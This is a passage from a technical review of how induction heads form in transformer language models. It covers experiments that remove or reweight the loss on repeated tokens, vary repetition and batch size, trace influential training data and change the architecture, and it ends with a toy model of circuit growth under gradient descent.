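HAPAX drops a token from the loss only if copying would have predicted it correctly. If "Aunt Sally" occurs early in a text, the loss leaves out "Sally" when it follows a later "Aunt", but still includes "Martha" if the text says "Aunt Martha" instead. The loss therefore never includes the second token of a repeated pair, and the best prediction after the second "Aunt" gives "Sally" a probability of zero. This rewards the model for avoiding repetition during training. The validation loss includes all the repeats, and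 the model does very badly on them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the token that followed an earlier occurrence appears again at 40% of matches. A predictor without induction gives that token a probability of 0.15, while a model that has learned to avoid repetition gives it 0.01. An ideal copier's loss per match is 0.18 nats lower than the ordinary predictor's and 1.18 nats lower than the repetition-avoiding model's. Using the second model as the baseline would overstate the loss reduction from copying more than sixfold.

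There is good evidence that the HAPAX model learned to avoid repetition. When the researchers tested it on repeated passages from Wikipedia, its accuracy rose and then fell during training. The peak was no higher than its accuracy on passages shown only once, so the early rise came from general knowledge of English. In the two extra runs, the model's in-context learning score stayed near zero for 1,800 steps and then became negative, meaning that the model predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th. Later positions contain more repeats, so a model that had learned to avoid repetition would do worse on them.

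Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the HAPAX model, six lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two of ten in the ordinary model. A head that suppresses the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token needs the same matching step as an induction head. Such a head lowers the training loss under HAPAX, which may be one reason some matching remained.

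So HAPAX makes copying harmful rather than just removing its benefit, and strong induction heads mostly fail to form under that condition. The experiment can't show how small a benefit would be enough for them to form. A more neutral test would drop every position where the current token has occurred before, whatever comes next. The model would then get no direct signal about whether to repeat, but the researchers would lose well over half of the training tokens.

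### What remains without the reward

Şahin and colleagues suggest another reason why some prefix matching survived. Previous-token heads can form without any reward for copying, and later heads may then use their output to match prefixes.

The researchers tested this by taking layer 4's output at step 5,000 of the ordinary run and inserting it into the same model at its random starting weights. At that step, layer 4 contained a strong previous-token head, but neither it nor any earlier layer contained a strong prefix-matching head. The insertion raised the highest prefix-matching score among the untrained later heads from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that stood out were also among the five best prefix-matching heads at the end of ordinary training. Two of the top three in the HAPAX model, which had started from identical weights, responded in the same way.

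This supports the idea that random starting weights can contain a weak version of the matching step, which training then strengthens. But the increase is small, and a score of 0.122 is far below that of a working induction head. The transplanted output also contains everything else the trained layers had learned by then, so the previous-token information may not account for the whole increase.

### Blocking the heads while the reward remains

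Before settling on HAPAX, the researchers tried to prevent induction heads directly by adding a loss penalty for attention to the token that an induction head would copy. When they calculated the penalty on separate random sequences, the model learned to avoid that attention pattern on those sequences but still copied in ordinary text. When they calculated it on the training text, prefix-matching scores fell everywhere, but the model could still copy random sequences because its heads had learned to attend one position further along and recover the token from there.

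In another attempt, the researchers reset the weights of any head whose prefix-matching score passed 0.3. A 160-million-parameter model then formed about three times as many induction heads as usual. When they also reset the optimizer's running record of past gradients for those heads, training stalled and the prefix-matching scores of all heads rose.

Models kept learning to copy as long as copying lowered the loss, even when the researchers penalized the usual attention pattern or repeatedly destroyed the heads. Removing the benefit of copying was much more effective at preventing it than either of these interventions. The penalty experiment also shows a weakness of the prefix-matching score, which can be low in a model that copies well.

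### Giving repeated tokens more or less weight

HAPAX compares full reward for copying with none. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) tests several levels of reward in a two-layer model with 3 million parameters, which has the same design as Hoogland and colleagues' model. Wang and Murfet used the susceptibility pattern that had separated the induction circuit from the other heads to choose the tokens. In a trained model, this pattern gives each token in the data a value, which is strongly negative for tokens that complete a repeated sequence. For example, rare technical terms in one biology abstract have strongly negative values from their second appearance onwards.

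They then trained new models in which tokens with values below −2 had a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 in the loss. Tokens with values above 0 kept a weight of 1, and those in between had intermediate weights. Four models at each level gave a consistent result:

| Weight of repeated tokens | Effect on the induction heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none formed |
| 1 | Formed as usual, typically one head and sometimes two |
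| 2 | Formed earlier, with higher prefix-matching scores |
| 4 | Formed earlier, with higher scores, and often three heads |

Because the selection favours successful repeats, a higher weight makes copying look more reliable as well as more important. If the same token follows again at 40% of matches, and each success has a weight of 4 and each failure a weight of 1, successes make up 73% of the total weight at those matches. Their share falls to 57% with a weight of 2, and to zero with a weight of 0, as in HAPAX.

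The previous-token heads, which form the first half of the circuit, followed the same trend, scoring low when the repeated tokens had no weight and higher when they had more. If these heads formed only because they help with short common sequences, removing the reward for induction should have left them mostly intact. Their low scores without it suggest that they attend so sharply to the previous token in large part because doing so helps with induction.

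But the tokens that Wang and Murfet removed include many inner pieces of rare words, so removing them also weakened the separate benefit of using previous-token heads to predict n-grams. The susceptibilities to word parts, word endings and numbers also changed somewhat, which confirms that the intervention affected more than induction.

A further problem is that multiplying the loss on a token by four multiplies both the benefit of the finished circuit and the gradient from that token at every training step. Either could make the circuit form earlier. The experiment shows that the loss weight on repeated tokens controls the circuit's formation, but it doesn't show that the size of the final benefit is the cause.

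### How much repetition is enough

Aoyama and colleagues changed the text instead of the loss. They generated sequences of 64 tokens from a bigram table built from English web text. The first half of each sequence contained no repeated tokens. In the second half, they controlled how often a token was a repeat (the frequency, $f$) and how often a repeated token was followed by a token that had also followed it earlier (the reliability, $r$). They trained 60 two-layer models, each with about 50 million parameters, one for every combination of ten frequencies and six reliabilities.

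At a frequency of $f = 0.1$, induction heads formed at every reliability tested from $r = 0.3$ upwards. At $r = 0.1$, they never formed, even when 90% of the tokens in the second half were repeats. Text with $f = 0.1$ and $r = 0.9$ contains as many repeated pairs as text with $f = 0.9$ and $r = 0.1$, yet only the first produced induction heads. So the number of repeated pairs can't determine whether the heads form.

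The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the highest prefix-matching score in each model. Its midpoint, where the predicted score is 0.5, lies at

$$r = 0.156\, f^{-0.378}$$

Heads form above this boundary, and weaker ones can form slightly below it. In the fit, raising the reliability by 1% has the same effect as raising the frequency by about 2.65%.

The payoff formula for an ideal copier is also steeper in reliability than in frequency. To compare them, the table gives the formula's payoff at points along the fitted boundary, in nats per token of the second half, for two possible values of $q$, the probability that a simpler predictor gives the repeated follower:

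| Frequency $f$ | Reliability at the boundary | Payoff if $q = 0.05$ | Payoff if $q = 0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.033 | 0.022 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.049 | 0.026 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.065 | 0.026 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.077 | 0.017 |

If $q$ is 0.10, copying reduces loss by close to 0.02 nats per token all along the boundary, while the frequency changes ninetyfold. We would expect this if heads formed whenever the reduction passed a fixed and rather small threshold. But Aoyama and colleagues did not measure $q$, and if it is 0.05, the reduction more than triples from one end of the boundary to the other. Each model also trained on only one billion tokens, so some models below the boundary might have formed heads with more training.

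The boundary can be badly wrong for real text. In 64-token stretches of CC-100, the web text on which the artificial sequences are based, the frequency is about 0.17 and the reliability 0.07. At that frequency, the boundary is at a reliability of 0.30, so induction heads should not form, but they do in models trained on this text with a context of 64 tokens. The Pile is above the boundary, with a frequency of 0.34 and a reliability of 0.35 at the same length.

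This is probably because repetition in real text is uneven. The artificial text gave every token the same reliability, while in real text a surname may be followed by the same token almost every time and "the" almost never. Suppose a tenth of the matches in CC-100 have a reliability of 0.7 and the rest have a reliability of 0, which keeps the average at 0.07. If $q$ is 0.05 at the reliable matches and a well-gated copier ignores the others, copying reduces the loss by about 0.026 nats per token, similar to the values along the boundary. Text with a low average reliability can therefore contain enough reliable repeats to make induction worthwhile.

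Even in artificial text, whether heads form depends on more than frequency and reliability. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the table from web text with invented ones. At $f = 0.1$ and $r = 0.3$, close to the boundary, heads formed only when the table had both a few very common tokens and groups of tokens with similar followers, as natural language does.

When the table made each token independent of the one before, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even with both rates at 0.9. This is surprising because a fixed table is then useless for predicting the repeats, so copying should help a lot. Other measures showed that some of these models did copy. Their heads raised the correct token's logit without the usual attention pattern, and the researchers could not explain how. These models may have learned to copy because it helped, but through some mechanism other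 than the standard induction circuit.

### What changes the timing

The same researchers also varied the repetition in natural text by selecting stretches of web text so that a chosen share contained at least one repeated pair. When only 30% of the stretches contained repeats, no induction heads formed. Above 30%, more repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply and reach a higher level, but had no statistically significant effect on when the rise began.

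Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emergence of Sparse Attention* that repetition in the training data does make such abilities emerge sooner. They used an artificial recall task, in which a model sees pairs of items and must supply the partner of one of them. Aoyama and colleagues point out that this task differs from language modelling and that its repetition involves whole sequences, so the two experiments didn't change exactly the same thing.

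The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. Aoyama and colleagues defined the emergence point as the first bend in a three-part line fitted to the prefix-matching score. If two curves start rising at the same point, the steeper one reaches any given score sooner, so a researcher who recorded when the score passed 0.5 could report earlier formation from the same curves. Aoyama and colleagues' estimate also suggested that the rise starts earlier with more repetition, but it was too uncertain to establish an effect. Together with the reweighting results, this makes it more likely than not that extra repetition speeds up the circuit's formation.

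Batch size and context length had much clearer effects on the emergence point. If $B$ is the number of sequences in each update and $C$ the number of tokens in each sequence, the number of updates before induction heads start to form is approximately

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

Each update processes $BC$ tokens, so the number of training tokens at that point is

$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

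Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates before induction heads emerge by about 23% but increases the number of tokens by about 55%. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula predicts emergence after about 46 million tokens. With 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, as in the Pythia models, it predicts emergence after about 820 million. Across 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between the predicted and observed points was 0.986.

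Model size had no detectable effect on when the heads began to form, even though copying a given repeat probably lowers the loss less in a larger model. Batch size is a cleaner test because changing it alters neither the text nor how much a finished circuit would lower the loss on that text. It greatly changed when the heads emerged, whether measured in updates or in tokens. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, too, the timing changed although the possible reduction in loss did not.

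The effect of context length is harder to interpret, because a longer context puts more tokens into each update but also contains more repeats and more wrong places to attend to. Aoyama and colleagues saw hints that very long contexts start to delay the formation of induction heads again, as Zucchet and colleagues found in their recall task. The formula may therefore fail at lengths where finding the right match becomes the main difficulty.

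### Which training text matters

The experiments so far chose tokens or statistics that ought to matter for induction. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, started from the heads and worked back to the text, using Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. For each training sample $z$, they estimated how much giving it slightly more weight would strengthen a particular head:

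$$I(z) = -\,\nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla f$$

Here $L(z)$ is the loss on the sample and $f$ measures how strongly the head raises the correct token's logit on repeated random sequences. The gradients are with respect to the head's own weights. $H$ describes the curvature of the loss, and its inverse accounts for weights moving further in directions where the loss is flat. The influence is positive if lowering the loss on the sample would also make the head copy more strongly. This measure leaves out effects that pass through other heads, such as a sample that first strengthens a previous-token head.

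The researchers then retrained the models to check these estimates. Removing the gradients of the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the induction heads. Duplicating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random samples had little effect.

The most influential samples were highly repetitive. They included XML, LaTeX, program code, database records and what looks like garbage, such as "Aczg" repeated over and over. The top 10% of samples with a positive influence contributed up to half of the total. It makes sense that repetitive samples have a disproportionate influence, because their repeats are extremely reliable and how much copying reduces the loss depends strongly on reliability.

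Chen and colleagues divided training into intervals of 100 steps and found these influential samples spread evenly across them, with no burst just before the heads formed. They also replaced the influential samples in steps 1,400 to 1,500, when the heads were forming, with influential samples from earlier or later intervals. All the substitutes worked better than random samples. The training text therefore offered a potential gain from copying throughout, and the abrupt rise in the prefix-matching score can't come from a sudden change in that text. It came from a change in how the network responded to it.

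The heads also continued to develop when the researchers masked the gradients of a random 95% of the samples in this window. Random masking leaves the mix of text the same, so copying is as valuable as before on the remaining samples, and the result doesn't show that the circuit needs very little reward. The masking mainly makes each update noisier, much like a smaller batch. Under Aoyama and colleagues' formula, cutting the batch to a twentieth would roughly triple the number of updates needed, so the heads would still form, but more slowly.

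Chen and colleagues propose that evidence for induction accumulates steadily until the number of training tokens reaches a critical threshold, and that influential samples make induction heads form sooner. A fixed token threshold doesn't fit the emergence formula, in which the required number of tokens grows with both batch size and context length. All the Pythia models use the same batch size and context length, so experiments on them alone would not reveal the mismatch.

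### Whether stronger induction improves anything else

To strengthen induction, Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the patterns in the 2,000 most influential samples and write programs that generate more text with those patterns. Adding this text while the heads were forming raised the prefix-matching scores at the end of the interval by 10% to 16%. In the 160-million-parameter model, patterns taken from the 14-million-parameter model worked better than patterns taken from the larger model itself.

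The extra text had no discernible effect on WikiText-103 loss or factual recall. A small effect would be hard to detect, and there is little reason to expect a lasting one. In the deletion and duplication experiments, the heads eventually reached similar scores with and without the intervention. If the circuit forms a few hundred steps sooner in one model, that model has lower loss during those steps, but afterwards the other model has much the same circuit.

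Aoyama and colleagues likewise found that forming induction heads earlier does not guarantee a better model. They fixed the context length and trained on one billion tokens. Increasing the batch size always made the heads start to form after fewer updates, but the final loss fell only up to a batch of 64 sequences and then rose. Because the number of tokens is fixed, larger batches leave fewer updates for learning everything else.

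Chen and colleagues report better in-context learning when induction heads are stronger, and worse when they are weaker. But they used a variant of the in-context learning score, and recalculating that score without copyable tokens showed that it mostly reflects copying. Şahin and colleagues tested learning from examples more directly, with 34 tasks such as naming a country's capital after seeing five other countries paired with their capitals. The HAPAX model answered 19.5% correctly and the ordinary model 20.6%. Some tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples. When the researchers excluded examples with the right answer, the HAPAX model's score rose to 22.1%, while the ordinary model's fell to 15.1% because it had been getting some answers right by copying them.

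## Experiments that change how hard the circuit is to build

The experiments in the previous section changed how much a network could gain by copying. Researchers can also keep the text fixed and change the architecture, so that the induction circuit needs more or fewer parts while the possible gain stays roughly the same. If making the circuit easier to build causes it to form sooner, or to form in networks that lacked it, the size of the gain can't be the whole explanation.

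### What a single layer would need

Sanford and colleagues measure the size of a one-layer transformer by multiplying its number of heads $h$, its embedding dimension $m$ and the number of bits $p$ it uses for each number. They prove that a one-layer model that always solves the induction task on texts of $n$ tokens must satisfy

$$hmp \ge c\,n$$

for some constant $c$, even if the vocabulary has only three symbols. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and dimensions is enough, and $p$ needs to grow only with the logarithm of $n$.

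The proof turns the task into a problem about sending messages. Alice has a string of $k$ bits and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. Alice's message must contain at least $k$ bits, because with a shorter one, two different strings would produce the same message. Now put Alice's bits at every second position of a text. Bob fills the positions in front of them, with a question mark before the bit he wants and zeros elsewhere, and the text ends with another question mark. If Alice has 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the text is

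> 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

The induction rule finds the earlier question mark and predicts the 0 that followed it, which is the bit Bob wants. At the last position, a head's output is a weighted average that splits into Alice's share and Bob's share:

$$Y = \frac{A + B}{Z_A + Z_B}$$

$A$ and $B$ are the weighted sums of what the head reads from Alice's and Bob's tokens, and $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ are the total weights. In a single layer, $A$ and $Z_A$ depend only on Alice's bits, their positions and the final question mark, so Alice can calculate them for every head and send them to Bob. Bob adds $B$ and $Z_B$ to them and computes the answer. The message takes $hmp$ bits, up to a constant factor, so $hmp$ must grow in proportion to $k$ and therefore to $n$.

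This argument fails for two layers because the first layer can copy Bob's question mark into the vector of the bit after it. Alice then can't calculate $A$ without knowing where Bob put the question mark. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that similar arguments give a lower bound for recognizing correctly nested brackets, so at least one other simple task is also hard for a single layer.

The theorem doesn't explain why ordinary one-layer language models fail at induction, though. A layer with 12 heads, a width of 768 and 16-bit numbers has $hmp \approx 147{,}000$, far above a context length of 8,192 tokens, so the bound doesn't exclude it. But the theorem allows computation of any size after the attention step. A one-layer solution could gather the whole text at the current position and search it there, which a real output layer is poorly equipped to do. Real one-layer models therefore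 probably fail as much because of what they can learn as because of the bound.

### Two layers are enough for longer matches

*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no feed-forward networks can perform basic induction. The first head can find the previous token from relative position alone, and the second can find the match from the content of the vectors alone.

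*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each are enough to match on any number of tokens $k$, if there is a feed-forward network between the layers. Earlier constructions used three layers, or a number of heads that grew with $k$. The task is to predict Markov chains of order $k$, in which each token depends on the $k$ tokens before it, by counting what followed earlier occurrences of the last $k$ tokens.

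In the construction, the first head summarizes the $k$ tokens before position $n$ as

$$v_n = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} 3^i\, e(x_{n-i})}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} 3^i}$$

where $e(x)$ is a vector with a 1 in the place for token $x$ and zeros elsewhere. Each token has three times the weight of the one after it, so the sum records their order. The feed-forward network then produces a second summary that ends with the current token. It isolates the oldest token, which has at least two thirds of the weight, removes it, and adds the current one. The second head compares the current position's second summary with the first summary at every earlier position, and the similarity is highest only where all $k$ tokens match.

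A model with one head per layer learned a similar pattern when trained on chains of order three. Its first-layer attention rose steadily over the three preceding tokens and was zero beyond them.

The construction also requires vectors of length $6S+3$ for a vocabulary of $S$ tokens, or about 300,000 for 50,000 tokens, and numerical precision that increases with $k$. A language model would have to use a more compact code and tolerate some errors. Still, the proof shows that the extra layer is needed only once, so the gain that Redwood Research found from matching on several tokens doesn't in principle need a third layer.

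### Mixing each key with the previous one

A standard transformer needs two layers for induction because a key in the first layer contains nothing about the preceding token. Olsson and colleagues removed this obstacle with a small change that they call smeared keys. Each head $h$ has one extra trainable number $\alpha^h$, which sets how much of each key comes from the previous position:

$$\hat{k}^h_j = \sigma(\alpha^h)\, k^h_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\, k^h_{j-1}$$

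The function $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. When the weight is close to 0, the key at "Sally" is almost entirely the key of "Aunt", but the head still copies the content at "Sally". A head at the second "Aunt" can therefore find the match and copy the right name without help from an earlier layer.

With smeared keys, one-layer models developed the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier. The training text was the same, so copying could also have lowered the ordinary one-layer model's loss, but that model had no practical way to build the circuit. Smeared keys made the circuit practical to build by replacing a whole attention head with one number.

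Deeper models could already form induction heads, so smeared keys changed only how easily they did so. The improvement came earlier in these models, which also fits Singh and colleagues' finding that the loss falls more sharply when the previous-token step works from the start.

The change had a larger effect in small models, and Olsson and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions about large ones. They interpret the result to mean that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for greatly increasing in-context learning, and that larger models may add other mechanisms. They measured the in-context learning score, not the average loss.

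### Giving attention access to neighbouring tokens

Later designs extend this idea and show its effect on the loss. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, let each head mix the previous position into its values as well as its keys:

$$\hat{K} = \alpha_1 K + \alpha_2\,\mathrm{Shift}(K), \qquad \hat{V} = \beta_1 V + \beta_2\,\mathrm{Shift}(V)$$

Here $K$ and $V$ hold the keys and values for all positions, and the shift moves them one position later. A head performs induction when it uses the previous token's key and the current token's value. Xu and colleagues prove that one such layer with one head can represent their mathematical version of induction exactly. The ordinary two-layer construction they compare it with only approximates this function, and it needs vectors twice as long because each position has to store two tokens.

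One experiment tested learning on random sequences in which a repeated token was always followed by the same token. An ordinary one-layer model struggled to learn the task. An ordinary two-layer model and a one-layer model with shifting both learned it perfectly, but the model with shifting learned much faster, with half as many parameters. An ordinary four-layer model learned no faster than the two-layer one. The mixing weights begin at random values, so some heads with shifting start close to the right setting by chance, which probably accounts for part of the speed.

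Shifting had no visible effect on a task that required memorizing which token followed each of about 200 pairs, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from a general advantage in learning short sequences.

Shifting consistently lowered the training loss in language models with 1.5 to 19 billion parameters. The average benchmark score rose from 36.5 to 38.6 for a model with 2.9 billion parameters and from 38.1 to 38.8 for the largest model. Extending the shift to two or three positions brought no further improvement. Easier induction may not be the only reason for the gains, because shifting may also make optimization more stable. At a very high learning rate, training diverged with all five random seeds for the ordinary model and with none for the shifted model.

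The trained mixing weights show how the larger models used the shift. Xu and colleagues classified the 128 key-value pairs in the 2.9-billion-parameter model by whether the current or the previous token had the larger weight:

| | Key mostly from current token | Key mostly from previous token |
|---|---|---|
| **Value mostly from current token** | 50 | 17 |
| **Value mostly from previous token** | 9 | 52 |

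The 17 pairs at the upper right have the arrangement needed for one-step induction. Random starting weights would put about 32 pairs in each group, so training moved heads away from this arrangement overall. Most ended up taking the key and the value mainly from the same token, as an ordinary head does. Making induction easier to build did not turn most of the model's heads into induction heads.

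Canon layers make neighbouring tokens available more widely. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, introduced them on the grounds that transformers have no direct way to pass information between neighbouring positions within a layer, which makes even simple recall inefficient. A Canon layer adds a learned mixture of the current and three preceding vectors:

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{i=0}^{3} w_i \odot h_{t-i}$$

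The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The design places such layers before and inside both the attention and feed-forward parts of each transformer layer, which increases the number of parameters by at most 0.15%. Even fixed random weights gave large gains on artificial tasks, so having the information available seems to matter more than exactly how it is mixed in.

When models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of real text, differences between random seeds mostly hid the benefit of Canon layers. A later part of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) repeated the comparison with better data and at least ten times as much text. Canon layers lowered WikiText perplexity from 13.67 to 13.17 at 1.3 billion parameters and from 9.60 to 9.19 at 8 billion, which is a drop in loss of about 0.04 nats in both cases. The 8-billion-parameter model with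 Canon layers also reached the ordinary model's final score on MMLU, a test of knowledge and problem solving, with about 30% fewer training tokens.

These models also improved at finding information in the text. When Allen-Zhu spread five people's birth years through about 4,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked the model for one of them, accuracy at 1.3 billion parameters rose from 39.8% to 93.1%. The new design also applied rotary position encoding to only a quarter of each head's dimensions, so the Canon layers may not account for all of the improvement.

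Canon layers give every part of the network direct access to short sequences, which helps with n-grams and with combining the pieces of a word as well as with induction, so the gain in loss doesn't isolate the benefit of making induction easier, either. The layers helped most in architectures that mixed neighbouring tokens least. Ordinary transformers and the simplest recurrent design gained most, while Mamba2, a recurrent design that already does more mixing, gained little. This supports the view that standard transformers have real difficulty getting information about neighbouring tokens, but induction is only one use of that information.

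Allen-Zhu reports that two recent open models, Inkling with 975 billion parameters and Marin with 535 billion, apply short convolutions to their keys. Their keys can therefore include the previous token without a separate previous-token head, so the usual reason that induction needs two layers doesn't apply to them.

### A separate output for copying

Godey and Artzi made a different part of the task easier. Their copy-paste language models add a second output that can point at any earlier token and copy it, much like the pointer models from before transformers. The output compares a query from the final vector $h_t$ at the current position with a key from the final vector at each position up to that one. It converts the scores into weights $\alpha_t(\tau)$ that add up to one, then adds up the weights of all positions that contain the same token:

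$$p_{\text{copy}}(v) = \sum_{\tau \le t,\; x_\tau = v} \alpha_t(\tau)$$

The final prediction mixes this distribution with that of the ordinary output:

$$p(v) = (1-\lambda_t)\,p_{\text{ordinary}}(v) + \lambda_t\,p_{\text{copy}}(v), \qquad \lambda_t = c_t(1-s_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the probability that the ordinary output assigns to a special "copy" token, and $s_t$ is the weight that the copying output puts on an extra option for returning to the ordinary prediction. The model learns all of this from the usual loss, without labels for where to copy.

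To continue "Aunt Sally" at the second "Aunt", the copying output must point at the earlier "Sally", so the final vector at "Sally" must still contain the information that "Aunt" came before it. The network's layers have to supply that information, but the copying output does the final matching and copying that an induction head would otherwise do.

Godey and Artzi trained models with full attention, models whose attention reached back only 256 tokens, and hybrids of the two. The copying output lowered perplexity in all of them:

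| Attention | Perplexity, 135M parameters | Gain (nats) | Perplexity, 1.7B parameters | Gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 16.33 → 15.83 | 0.031 | 9.17 → 9.06 | 0.012 |
| Hybrid | 16.37 → 15.84 | 0.033 | 9.20 → 9.06 | 0.015 |
| Last 256 tokens only | 16.89 → 16.02 | 0.053 | 9.65 → 9.24 | 0.043 |

The gain is largest when the rest of the network can't attend far back, because the copying output can still draw on the whole text. It is smaller in the larger models, although the two sizes were tested on different documents. The 1.7-billion-parameter model with full attention reached the ordinary model's final loss 1.25 times as fast. Adding Grave and colleagues' neural cache to the ordinary models after training barely changed their perplexity, so these models gain from copying only if they learn it during training.

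The gain from copying also depends on how well the model could predict the text without it. The smallest full-attention model was trained only on English. Its copying output reduced perplexity by about 2% on ordinary English web text and by 14% to 22% on five other languages (a loss reduction of 0.15 to 0.25 nats). The payoff formula for an ideal copier implies the same pattern, since copying helps more when the baseline gives the repeated token a low probability.

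The copying output also reduced the number of induction heads. Godey and Artzi gave the 1.7-billion-parameter models the same 64 random tokens twice and counted the heads with prefix-matching scores above 0.3. Ordinary models had 13 to 15 such heads out of 768, while copy-paste models had 4. The copy-paste models with full or hybrid attention still repeated random sequences almost perfectly at every length tested. The ordinary full-attention model did worse than a uniform guess when the whole sequence was 2,048 tokens long.

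### What the copying output's gain measures

The ordinary model already copies with its induction heads, so the 0.031 nats measure the improvement over a model that can copy, not the value of copying itself. Godey and Artzi also give evidence that most of this improvement comes from the new output's effect on training.

Their explanation is that the copying output passes a more complete gradient back to the layers below than the ordinary output does. The loss produces one gradient value for each of the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary. The ordinary output compresses these values into a vector as wide as the model, which is only 576 entries in the smallest model, and loses over 99% of the gradient's magnitude. The copying output has one value for each earlier position instead of one for each vocabulary token, and it loses much less, especially early in a text.

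To test this, the researchers kept the copying output but blocked its gradient from reaching the rest of the network:

| Model (135M parameters, full attention) | Loss | Gain | Average weight on copying ($\lambda_t$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.794 | – | – |
| Copy-paste | 2.763 | 0.031 | 0.091 |
| Copy-paste, gradient blocked | 2.786 | 0.008 | 0.036 |

About three quarters of the gain disappeared. But blocking the gradient also stopped the network from learning features that the copying output could use. The lost 0.023 nats therefore comes from both worse copying and a weaker general training signal, and the experiment can't separate the two.

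Copy-paste models also improved on tokens they almost never copied, which better copying alone would not explain. On a synthetic task where every sequence repeats a single symbol, the ordinary model reached only 34% accuracy with a vocabulary of 512,000 symbols, while the copy-paste model solved the task at every vocabulary size. A network can therefore have trouble learning to repeat a token even when finding it is trivial.

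The test with individual bytes supports the same conclusion. A byte-level model has only 257 possible outputs, fewer than the width of the network, so the ordinary output doesn't have to discard any of the gradient. The copy-paste model gave copying an average weight of 0.11, slightly more than the token-level model did, but its loss was 0.6918 nats per byte, compared with 0.6908 for the ordinary model. Copying may still be useful for bytes, but the ordinary network could probably already capture its benefit through attention, so a second way to copy added nothing.

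The blocked model's early results better indicate how much copying helps a network that can't yet do it well. After 1 billion training tokens, its loss was 0.029 nats below the ordinary model's, but the difference shrank to 0.010 by 5 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that induction heads start to form after about 530 million tokens at this batch size and context length. Plausibly, the copying output helped while the ordinary model's induction heads were immature and became mostly redundant later. Even the 0.029 nats is not the full benefit of induction, because the copying output had to use features that the network had learned for other purposes.

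### Whether training seeks depth

These experiments suggest that induction circuits span multiple layers because the architecture requires it. When a single layer can perform induction, models learn to use it, and deeper models acquire in-context learning sooner. Xu and colleagues' test of a four-layer model showed that extra layers alone don't speed up learning. If training inherently favoured two-layer circuits, we would expect easier shallow solutions to make less difference.

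But training may still favor shallow computation. If it did, a network would use the one-layer route when it became available. The network would also do so if depth didn't matter but the one-layer route had fewer parts to learn. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a one-layer and a two-layer route that reduced the loss equally and were equally easy to learn apart from their depth. Smeared keys don't provide this, because they remove both a layer and a learning problem.

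A few induction heads still form in copy-paste models, even though exact copying at the output should leave less for them to gain. One likely reason is that the copying output acts only at the end, so no later layer can use what it finds, whereas later layers can process an induction head's result further. Olsson and colleagues describe a head in their 40-layer model that a copying output could not replace. It matched prefixes well, with a score of 0.85, but scored only 0.20 for direct copying. It helped the model translate between languages, and they suspect that later layers had to process its output first.

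The drop from about 14 heads to 4 may also exaggerate how much induction disappeared. Copy-paste models usually concentrated induction in a single sharp head, while an ordinary model may spread it across several weaker ones. Switching off the remaining heads with the copying output still active would measure how much they lower the loss. If they lower it very little, then even a small reduction in loss can sustain a circuit that spans several layers, and training can't be strongly biased against depth.

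## Why gradient descent can find the circuit

Several groups have worked out how gradient descent builds an induction circuit in simplified transformers, starting from random weights that barely perform induction. A toy model with two numbers makes their results easier to follow.

### A toy circuit with two parts

Suppose a circuit has two parts with strengths $a$ and $b$, and the loss depends only on their product:

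$$L = L_0 - g\,a\,b$$

At full strength, $a = b = 1$, the circuit lowers the loss by $g$, so $g$ is the payoff. Gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, changes each strength in proportion to the slope of the loss:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = g\,b, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = g\,a$$

Each part grows at a rate set by the other. If both start at a small value $\varepsilon$, they grow exponentially and reach full strength after a time

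$$T = \frac{1}{g}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

With $g = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this takes 46 time units. Halving $g$ to 0.05 doubles the time to 92, while making the starting strengths ten times smaller adds only 23 units to the original 46. The loss hardly changes for most of this period. Halfway through, both strengths are 0.1 and the circuit has reached 1% of its full loss reduction. About 60% of the reduction comes in the last tenth of the time. A plateau followed by a sudden drop therefore doesn't require a sudden change in the data or training settings.

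If both strengths start at exactly zero, they stay there, however large $g$ is. But if the first part also lowers the loss by itself, which adds a term $-h\,a$ to the loss, it grows even while the second is at zero, and the second then grows too. With $h = 0.01$, a tenth of $g$, both parts start at exactly zero and reach full strength within 31 time units.

Weight decay, a common training setting that continually shrinks the weights, slows this growth. If it shrinks each strength at a rate $\kappa$, two equal strengths grow at the rate $g - \kappa$, so the circuit forms only if $g > \kappa$. The payoff therefore determines how fast the circuit grows and whether it can outgrow weight decay, but something else must supply the initial signal.

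The number of parts also matters. Take a circuit with three parts and a loss of $L_0 - g\,a\,b\,c$. The table gives the time to full strength when some parts already work perfectly and the rest start at 0.01:

| Parts left to learn | Time units |
|---|---|
| One | 10 |
| Two | 46 |
| Three | 990 |

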